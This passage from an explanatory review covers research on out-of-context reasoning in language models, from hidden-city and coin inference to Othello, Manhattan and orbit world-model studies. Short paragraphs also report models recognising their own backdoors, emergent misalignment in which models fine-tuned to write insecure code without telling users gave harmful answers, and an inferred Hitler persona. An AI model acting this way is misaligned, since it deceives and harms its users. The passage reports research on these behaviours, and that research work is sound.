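| Which two unnamed functions were in use | Three inputs and outputs from one of them | Low scores, but above the baseline |
| The values of eight variables, each 0 or 1 | Whether the sum of several is odd or even | Gave the right value a probability of 80%, where guessing gives 50% |

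A single coin flip reveals very little about a coin's bias, so telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time takes at least 122 flips for 90% confidence. Even in a sample of that size, the share of heads varies by about 4 percentage points, and the midpoint between the two coins is only 5 points from each. When asked to choose between 0.7 and 0.8, every model preferred 0.8, but the models trained on the 0.8 coin preferred it more strongly. From this difference alone, the team could correctly identify which coin a model was trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models. The models also exaggerated what they had seen, giving heads a probability above 90% for the 80% coin, and the team doesn't know why.

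The parity task is easiest to follow with three variables, each either 0 or 1. Suppose that X1 + X2 is odd, X2 + X3 is even and X1 + X2 + X3 is odd. Since X2 + X3 is even, X1 must be 1 to make the sum of all three odd. X2 must then be 0 because X1 + X2 is odd, and X3 must be 0 because X2 + X3 is even. In the real task, each example gave the parity of four to six variables, and the model had to combine many examples to find any one value.

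Success at defining functions was uneven. The average across 19 functions was 43%, against a baseline of 3%, which the team measured by asking about one function and checking for the definition of another. GPT-3.5 could define x − 1 about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5. It often answered x + 2 or x + 3 instead, so it had apparently learned the kind of function but not the constant. In a separate run it could define x + 883, so large constants weren't the problem.

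GPT-3.5 could also run the functions backwards. Given an output, it supplied a matching input 60% of the time, compared with a baseline of 11%, although it had been trained only to predict outputs from inputs. *Connecting the Dots* suggests that the reversal curse doesn't apply here because the functions are simple and the model can already invert functions of this kind.

### The same evidence in the prompt

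The team also gave GPT-3.5 up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt, again without a chain of thought. This essentially failed on the city, coin and parity tasks. It beat the baseline on the two function tasks but did worse than fine-tuning. With the city examples in the prompt, GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5 but worse than the fine-tuned models.

With two-hop questions, by contrast, models do better when the facts are in the prompt. The comparison here is uneven, though, because fine-tuning used thousands of relevant examples and the team chose the tasks to show what fine-tuning could do. However, going from 10 examples in the prompt to 200 made little difference, so the number of examples may not matter much. A model that could write out its reasoning might well locate a city from a handful of distances, but the team did not test this.

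The fine-tuned models probably inferred the city during training. They could instead have memorised the distances and worked out the city only when asked, but that seems unlikely if GPT-3.5 can't work it out with the distances in its prompt.

GPT-4 got better average scores than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the team gave to both. (The team didn't fine-tune GPT-4 on the named functions because it would have cost too much.) GPT-4 predicted distances more accurately, with an error of about 180 km. On coins, parity and the unnamed functions, it was no better at the training task, so its advantage came from how it used the information. For example, it could tell biased coins from fair ones, though it was no better than GPT-3.5 at giving the exact bias.

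OpenAI hasn't published how the two models or their fine-tuning differ, so we can't tell whether size explains this result. The team also trained two sizes of Llama 3 on the parity task. The version with 8 billion weights was better than the one with 70 billion at stating a variable's value, but worse at some questions that required using it.

### One vector for every question

Training on distances can only help the model answer a question about food if it changes something that both kinds of question use. The obvious candidate is the model's internal representation of "City 50337". GPT-3.5 already connects Paris with a position on the map, a country and a cuisine. If training makes "City 50337" produce similar activity to "Paris", the model can use all of those connections when asked about the unnamed city. Gradient descent could plausibly find this change. Each example changes the weights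 differently, but the parts of these updates that help with all 5,045 examples add up, while the parts that help with only one tend to cancel out.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, tested a version of this idea on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, which they attached to a single layer. They recorded the add-on's output at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson. Almost all the outputs lay along the same line, so the add-on did little more than add one fixed vector.

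They also left out the add-on and trained only a vector v. Wherever the code name appeared, they added v to the model's activity h in one layer:

h′ = h + v

For the cities and functions compared, this worked at least as well as fine-tuning. Everything Gemma learned about the hidden city had to be in v, so the result is good evidence that changing one representation can be enough.

What v does is less clear from the experiments. The trained vectors bore little resemblance to the difference between the activity for the real name and the activity for the code name, which would be the natural guess. Repeating the training with a different random start also gave a different vector. When the researchers converted a Tokyo vector into token scores, the top tokens were fragments such as "teger" and "URI". The method was also sensitive to the choice of layers. Fine-tuning all the layers at once produced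 almost no inference about cities or functions, and the Tokyo vectors worked only in layers 14 to 16.

Wang and colleagues didn't test the coins, the parity task or the unnamed functions. The unnamed functions are the hardest to explain this way, since they have no code name to attach a vector to. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) uses a related method for stated relations such as a < b and b < c. The method trains only the embeddings of new tokens, so whatever the model infers about a new item must come from its embedding.

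Some readers doubt that this counts as reasoning. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *Connecting the Dots* found the results unsurprising, arguing that the model must already have some way to represent the concept and that fine-tuning will eventually make the new name trigger it. Wang and colleagues propose something similar. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, allows that in such cases part of the reasoning may happen during training, as the model finds a way to compress the data. The disagreement seems to be mostly about the word "reasoning", since nobody disputes that the model ends up with an answer that no training example contained.

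### Habits and personas

A model can also infer something about its own behaviour. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to choose the riskier of two options, such as a 50% chance of $100 over a guaranteed $50. The training questions avoided words such as "risk". When the researchers asked the model for one word to describe its attitude to risk, it answered "bold" 54% of the time, "aggressive" 23% and "reckless" 20%. A version trained on the opposite choices always answered "cautious".

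Betley and colleagues call this behavioural self-awareness, but the model also tended to describe other people, such as the user's friend Lucy, as risk-seeking. A general push towards the idea of risk would explain both descriptions without any self-examination. Wang and colleagues found that a fixed vector could produce the self-descriptions in Gemma, and the vector from training on safe choices favoured tokens such as "cautious" and "lowering". However, models can learn a narrower connection. When Betley and colleagues added questions about six other people to the training data, with ordinary answers, the effect on other people almost vanished, even for people who weren't in that data.

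The models could sometimes recognise that they had a backdoor, a behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. They could not give an example of the trigger, perhaps because of the reversal curse. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) also used single vectors to recover behaviour that models had learned in fine-tuning.

Narrow training can have much broader effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, another 2025 paper, Betley and other colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. A later experiment by some of the same researchers is closer to the unnamed city. Each training example gave a harmless personal detail, such as a liking for Wagner, and no single detail identified anyone. Together the details matched Adolf Hitler,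 and the fine-tuned model took on his persona. Evans, who worked on both studies, lists the Hitler experiment alongside the unnamed city as a case of connecting the dots.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) applies a similar idea to source reliability, discussing earlier findings that models learn more from sources whose claims agree with the rest of their training data. To do this, a model has to infer a source's reliability from many documents, none of which needs to state that reliability.

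### Tracing answers back to pretraining

All these experiments used fine-tuning on narrow sets of examples. A fifth of the city examples were about City 50337, whereas in pretraining the clues to a fact may be scattered among billions of unrelated pages. Treutlein and colleagues think this scattering could make inference harder, though the greater variety of pretraining text might help.

The nearest evidence from pretraining comes from Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They used the influence functions of Grosse and colleagues to estimate which training documents had made a model's answer more likely. For a document x, the influence is

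influence(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, f(θ) is the log-probability of the answer and L(x) is the loss on the document. The two gradients (∇) show how f and L change with each weight. H describes how sharply the overall training loss curves, and so how far the weights would move if the document counted for slightly more in training. A score of 1 means the document raised the log-probability of the answer by 1.

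The team scored 5 million documents, or about 2.5 billion tokens, for 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions on each of two Cohere Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. The reasoning questions were simple mathematics, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line, and the models wrote out their steps. Even this took a lot of computation, because ranking the full pretraining text for one question would take about as much as pretraining.

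Among the 500 most influential documents, the team found the answers to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. It almost never found the answers to the reasoning questions there, even when they occurred elsewhere in the sample.

A document that helped with one slope question tended to help with others that used different numbers. This kind of overlap appeared in three of the four combinations of model and task, but not for factual questions. For most slope questions, several of the top 100 documents showed how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematical notation. Each document also usually had less influence on a reasoning answer than on a factual one. The models therefore seem to have learned a method from many documents that use it.

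These scores are estimates that cover only the feed-forward weights and treat the layers as independent. The team checked them by removing high-scoring documents from a fine-tuning set and training again, which lowered accuracy more than removing random documents did. Repeating this check on pretraining would take too much compute. The 2.5 billion tokens are also only a sample, so they may not include a document that contains a worked answer, though this should affect the factual questions at least as much.

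The findings show that a model can learn one reusable skill from many documents during pretraining. During fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 inferred that the unnamed city was Paris, but the findings do not show that a model inferred an unstated fact like this during pretraining.

Other researchers have trained models directly on "procedural data", meaning sequences generated by explicit algorithms. This is narrower than what Ruis and colleagues mean by procedural knowledge. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that certain kinds of this data improve certain algorithmic skills. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that training on this data first improves later pretraining on language, code and mathematics. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* found weaker results, so the size of the benefit is still uncertain.

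### Removing a fact from the training text

Treutlein and colleagues ran their experiment because a developer might delete every statement of a dangerous fact, such as one about making a pathogen, and the model might still infer it from the laboratory protocols that remain. Their results show that deleting the statements isn't always enough. The same is true of simple word counts. When Karkada and colleagues erased the counts of how often months appear together, the months still kept their order.

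But much less was missing in the city experiment than would be in that case. GPT-3.5 had read a great deal about Paris and lacked only the link between Paris and a number. If Wang and colleagues are right, fine-tuning steers the model towards a concept it already has. It would not already have a dangerous recipe that the developer had removed completely, so it would have to construct the recipe from parts. The mistakes with Ankara and x + 5 also suggest that hints often give a model the general idea without the exact details, and a recipe depends on exact details.

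The findings of Ruis and colleagues raise a different problem, because a model that has learned a general method may be able to work out a deleted answer in its chain of thought. Deleting the documents that teach the method would probably also make the model worse at many harmless tasks.

Treutlein and colleagues judged in 2024 that the models of the time were unlikely to infer anything complex enough to be dangerous. That judgement may be out of date, because newer models are much better at combining facts without written reasoning. Searching the training text can't reveal what a model has inferred from it, so a developer who removes a fact from the text also needs to test the trained model on that fact and its consequences.

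## Othello, Manhattan and planetary orbits as tests of a world model

When GPT-3.5 identified the unnamed city as Paris, it could draw on everything it had read about Paris in pretraining. Researchers have also trained small networks from scratch, each on a single kind of sequence, to investigate the more basic question of whether a network that learns only to continue such sequences also learns how the process behind them works.

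*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) defines a world model as an understandable model of the process that produces the training sequences. For a board game, it would include the current position and how each move changes it. A network without a world model could still usually give the right continuation by relying on a long list of correlations. Other researchers set stricter conditions for what counts as a world model, which explains part of the disagreement over the results.

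### A board the network never saw

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a row of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal can therefore depend on discs that have changed colour several times.

Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as C5 or E3, with one token per square. The network was never given the rules, a picture of the board or which squares are neighbours. On new games, its top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorising, the team trained another network on data with no games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only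 0.02%.

The team then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares, not much better than on an untrained network. More flexible probes misclassified only 1.7% in the best layer. A flexible probe can compute part of the answer itself, but the same kind of probe misclassified about 26% of squares on an untrained network.

The researchers tested whether Othello-GPT uses this board by changing its internal activity until the probe's output showed a different colour for one disc. They then compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors per position was 2.68 without the change and 0.12 with it. On positions that no legal game can reach, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is strong evidence of a world model, because a network that had only learned which lists of moves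 are common would have little basis for predicting legal moves in an impossible position.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the result with a listener who hears only the moves of a game and starts calling out legal ones. The players then find two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches their board. The intervention is like swapping a seed for one of the other kind and hearing the listener's calls change to match the new layout.

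### Mine and yours

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained to identify discs as black or white, while Othello-GPT represents a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The direction for "mine" therefore means black on one turn and white on the next, so no single linear formula for "black" fits both. Linear probes trained for "mine", "yours" and "empty" raised accuracy from about 75% to 99.6%. This representation also suits the task, since the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when stated in these terms.

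Interventions also became simpler. Adding one vector to change a disc from "yours" to "mine" left 0.10 errors per position, and adding one for "empty" to erase a disc left only 0.02.

But the internal board doesn't explain everything Othello-GPT does. From about the middle of the game, the network often worked out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common as the board filled up. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler cues may be enough when few squares are empty and most of those are legal. Changing the internal board still changed the moves late in the game, so the network seems to use both methods. A 2024 analysis by the LessWrong user jylin04 and others describes Othello-GPT's calculations as a bag of heuristics. This may be consistent with the earlier findings, because many local rules could together produce an accurate board.

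The result has held up in other models. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board layout without labelled examples, with up to 99% accuracy, and found that the models had learned very similar features.

### Two routes to the same corner

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned Manhattan taxi trips into sequences that gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east". The street map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. A transformer trained on shortest routes gave a legal next turn almost 100% of the time. For new pairs of places, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. A linear probe identified the current intersection 91% of the time.

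The team used a simple game to show why legal moves are weak evidence of a world model. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, still makes a legal choice in over 99% of positions because a column is seldom full.

Their own test looks further ahead. If two drivers reach the same corner by different routes and have the same destination, the same continuations are open to both. In symbols, routes s and t lead to the same state exactly when, for every continuation x,

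s followed by x is legal ⇔ t followed by x is legal

A model that correctly tracks its location should therefore allow the same continuations after either route. The researchers generated up to 30 continuations after one route, using only turns to which the model gave a probability above 1%. They then checked whether each turn also had a probability above 1% after the other route. If any turn did not, the model failed on that pair. They call this the compression test, because the model has to reduce many histories to one state.

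They also forced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with other legal ones. These are the results for networks trained on three kinds of route:

| Training routes | Passed compression test | Valid trips, no detours | Valid trips, 10% detours | Valid trips, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with varying traffic | 5% | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 50% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

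A companion test used routes that led to different states, so the model should have allowed different continuations. The network trained on random walks found all the real differences, while the one trained on shortest routes found 20% of them. The second network had apparently learned how good routes usually go, and couldn't recover after leaving one.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each network's routes implied. Their algorithm added a false street only when a route made no sense on the real map. The map for the random-walk network had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and flyovers above other streets. Correct routes with random errors added at the same rate gave a map much closer to Manhattan, so the network's errors were not just random slips. (The algorithm used random pairs of places, on which more of the networks' routes were wrong than usual.)

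Yet the random-walk network also coped with most detours despite its impossible map, so such a map doesn't always make navigation fragile. *World Modeling in Transformers*, a September 2026 study, examined a network trained on the same kind of data and found a "highly faithful internal map" of Manhattan. A driver with a perfect map can still get lost by misjudging where he is, and a network might make the same mistake. The study concludes that researchers need to explain how a network tracks its position and uses its map, as well as determine whether it has one.

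The compression test is also strict. If the 30 continuations contain 50 turns each, a model that wrongly treats one turn in 2,000 differently after the two routes would fail about half the time, as the random-walk network did. That network passed 100% of the time when the researchers checked only the next turn, so its 50% failure rate is compatible with small errors that add up over long routes. The collapse of the shortest-route network after a few detours is hard to explain this way.

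On the same tests, Othello-GPT trained on random games passed the compression test 98% of the time and kept making legal moves when half of its moves were replaced at random. A version trained on expert games passed 0% of the time, and with 10% of its moves replaced, only 5% of its games remained valid. Random games and random walks include many positions that sensible players and drivers avoid. But the random datasets were also far larger, so the experiments don't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

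Later networks have done better on Manhattan. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports large gains from 48 narrow layers instead of 12 wide ones, perhaps because tracking a position takes many steps. Its test pairs required less long-range planning, so its scores are not directly comparable with the original scores. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) changed the training objective and improved compression and resistance to detours.

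### Orbits without a law of gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the geometry of their elliptical orbits. Isaac Newton later explained those orbits with a law of force that also applied to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law. They trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is the maximum).

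Their test was to see how the network adapted to a new task with little data. A network that thinks in terms of masses, positions and velocities should quickly learn a quantity that depends on them simply. Newton's law gives one such quantity, the force between the sun and a planet:

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers trained the network further on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched the network's predictions. The program found a different formula in each of five samples, none close to Newton's. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass. When the same search was applied to a simple comparison method that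 had received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law all five times.

Part of the difficulty came from the data. A small planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, so the network couldn't infer m₂, which the formula needs, from the positions. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by giving the network two force values from each test system. The network also failed on systems of two bodies with similar masses. A more serious limit is that the planets in the main simulation did not attract one another, so every orbit was an exact ellipse. Kepler's laws predict such orbits perfectly, so learning a law of force would not have improved the network's predictions of position. If the planets had noticeably disturbed one another's orbits, predictions based on ellipses alone would have had errors that a law of force could remove.

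### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found another cause in how positions were turned into tokens. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token. Neighbouring intervals started with unrelated embeddings, and training only partly put them in order. A linear probe for position had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit looked like four blurred clusters in the embeddings. Without accurate distances, the network could hardly have calculated a force that depends on distance.

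Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then built up from step to step until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding noise to the positions during training taught the networks to correct such errors.

They also varied how many earlier positions a network could use. Two are enough in Newton's physics, provided the time step Δt is short:

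next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

Suppose a planet is on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where the sun's pull at that distance is 1, and the time step Δt is 0.2. One step ago the planet was at (0.980, −0.199), and it is now at (1, 0). Without gravity it would continue in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull reduces the first coordinate by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, which gives the correct next position, (0.980, 0.199). A network given only two positions can therefore predict the next one well by calculating the pull.

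| Positions in context | Probe for force (R²) | Probe for the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the network represented the ellipse accurately and predicted better than the other network, since a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. A network can therefore predict better with a less fundamental model of the same motion. But this does not directly answer the earlier result, because the sun's pull followed the same formula in every system, which made the force easier to represent. The researchers also relied on probes and did not test whether their network could adapt to predicting forces from a few examples.

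In Othello, adapting to a new task is also a harder test than probing. Vafa and colleagues gave every board a random label of 0 or 1 and trained an Othello network further on 100 examples. When different move lists led to the same board, the network labelled them consistently no more often than an untrained network did. It tended to confuse different boards that had the same legal next moves. This may not be a serious flaw, because a transformer can look back at the whole list of moves each turn and doesn't need to have the full board ready for every purpose. Pretraining did help with larger sets of examples. The pretrained network identified which player had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for an untrained one.

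### Fractured representations

All these networks predicted familiar sequences well, but only some coped with changes. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), by Kumar and colleagues, offers a general explanation, the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. It proposes that ordinary training tends to split one piece of knowledge into several disconnected copies (fracture) and to entangle those copies with unrelated functions, so that changing one behaviour affects others that should be independent. Kumar and colleagues use this hypothesis to challenge the belief that representations improve automatically as models get larger.

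A fractured map of Manhattan might represent the same corner as several places, depending on how the driver got there. This would fit the results for the shortest-route network, whose faults became obvious only on the compression test and on detours. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the more general point that two networks can agree on all the usual data and still respond differently to an intervention.

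The Othello results show that such fracturing isn't inevitable. Othello-GPT passed the compression test, and one vector was enough to change a disc and all the moves that depended on it. Explanations narrower than the hypothesis could also explain the Manhattan and orbit results, such as too little variety in the routes and an unsuitable way of writing coordinates.

### From small networks to language models

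The networks in the original Othello, Manhattan and orbit experiments had at most 1.5 billion weights, and each learned from one kind of sequence. A large language model is trained on thousands of books that contain Newton's law and can write the law down when asked, but it may not use the law without being prompted to. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions and ten values of the force on it, without saying that the values were forces. The models predicted most of the remaining values poorly. The test was small, with five solar systems, and all three models date from 2025.

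In a 2024 test, GPT-4 solved every puzzle about three people in three seats when the clues fixed the whole arrangement. The researchers then gave it pairs of different clue sets that left the same arrangements possible. In 79% of cases, it accepted some further statement after one set but rejected it after the other.

Newer tests suggest that language models still have trouble keeping track of a changing situation. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that even strong models are unreliable at predicting what happens next in text-based games, especially when something changes without the player acting. Models trained to make such predictions do much better. *World Agent* (2026) tested eight models on running a simulated world over time. Their scores fell steadily as the researchers provided less ready-made structure, and every model was weakest at checking causes. Both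 kinds of test score only the answers, so they can't show whether a model lacks a world model or has one but loses track of the current state.

### Prediction as compression

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that predicting text well enough requires understanding what produced it. In 2023 he gave the example of a detective novel that reveals the culprit on its last page. To predict the name, a reader has to follow the plot. Pachocki relies on a similar idea when he uses prediction error to measure intelligence.

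A model with a lower loss can compress text into a smaller file, and *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) treats language modelling and compression as equivalent. It is less certain that pressure to compress also pushes a model towards the rules that produced the data. The argument is that if those rules are simple, a short description of the data would use them.

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) showed that Chinchilla, a language model trained mainly on text, could also compress images and sound. It compressed pieces of photographs to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, a common image format. It compressed recorded speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC, an audio format. These percentages don't count the model itself, whose 70 billion weights would take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Chinchilla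 presumably compressed the speech by picking up regularities in the sound, without understanding the words, so good compression alone is weak evidence of understanding.

Othello-GPT supports the argument, because a network trained to predict moves learned to represent the board that determines them. The orbit network shows the argument's limit, because training on prediction favours a deeper rule only where it predicts better than a shallower one, and in that simulation Newton's law could not improve on ellipses. Defenders of the argument can reply that varied enough text will eventually reveal the errors of every shallow rule, as detours did for the shortest-route network, but none of these small experiments can test that.

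Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, expects text prediction to fall short of human-level intelligence no matter how far it advances. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) notes that his 2022 position paper gives a predictive world model a major role in autonomous machines. In his design, a system learns to predict abstract features of what it observes and uses those predictions to plan its actions. In September 2026, Alliancy reported that he still considered language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

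The Manhattan and orbit results illustrate his worry, but they can't establish his conclusion, which concerns every future system trained on text. Nor does replacing text with video automatically solve the problem. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) cites work in which video generators imitated similar cases from their training instead of learning general physical principles, even at large scale. (LeCun's design avoids predicting every pixel, so this result doesn't count directly against it.)

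### The octopus and the meaning of words

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller make a different objection in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and begins to reply in place of one of the islanders. It can keep up small talk, but when a bear attacks the other islander and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus can't give useful advice because it has never connected the words with bears or sticks. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning.

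Othello-GPT is evidence against one common version of this scepticism, the claim that training on sequences can produce only surface correlations. It doesn't refute Bender and Koller, because a structure can match the world without being connected to a particular part of it. The network's internal board would match a game played with coloured lamps as well as one played with discs, and nothing in its training could show which game the moves came from.

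Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that meaning doesn't depend mainly on a connection between words and things in the world, because a concept gets much of its meaning from its role among other concepts. A person can understand "prime number" or "justice" without having perceived either, and text contains a lot of information about how such concepts relate. Piantadosi and Hill also argue that researchers can't tell whether a model has meanings just by looking at its design or training objective, and have to examine how its internal states relate to each other.

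*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) accepts that this kind of theory suits language models, but objects that it only loosens the link to the world and doesn't explain how a model's words acquire one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a proposal by Mandelkern and Linzen that would explain this. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it, because they belong to a community that uses the name. A model trained on that community's text might be able to refer to the galaxy in the same way.

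These replies differ in how much an experiment could help. If meaning is a matter of conceptual role, probes and interventions can provide direct evidence, and Pavlick argues that the whole question is ultimately empirical. But even an accurate internal map can't settle the question if meaning requires a link to the speaker's intentions or to real objects. In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. Many newer models also learn from images or from the results of running programs, so Bender and Koller's argument about form alone would need changes to apply to them.
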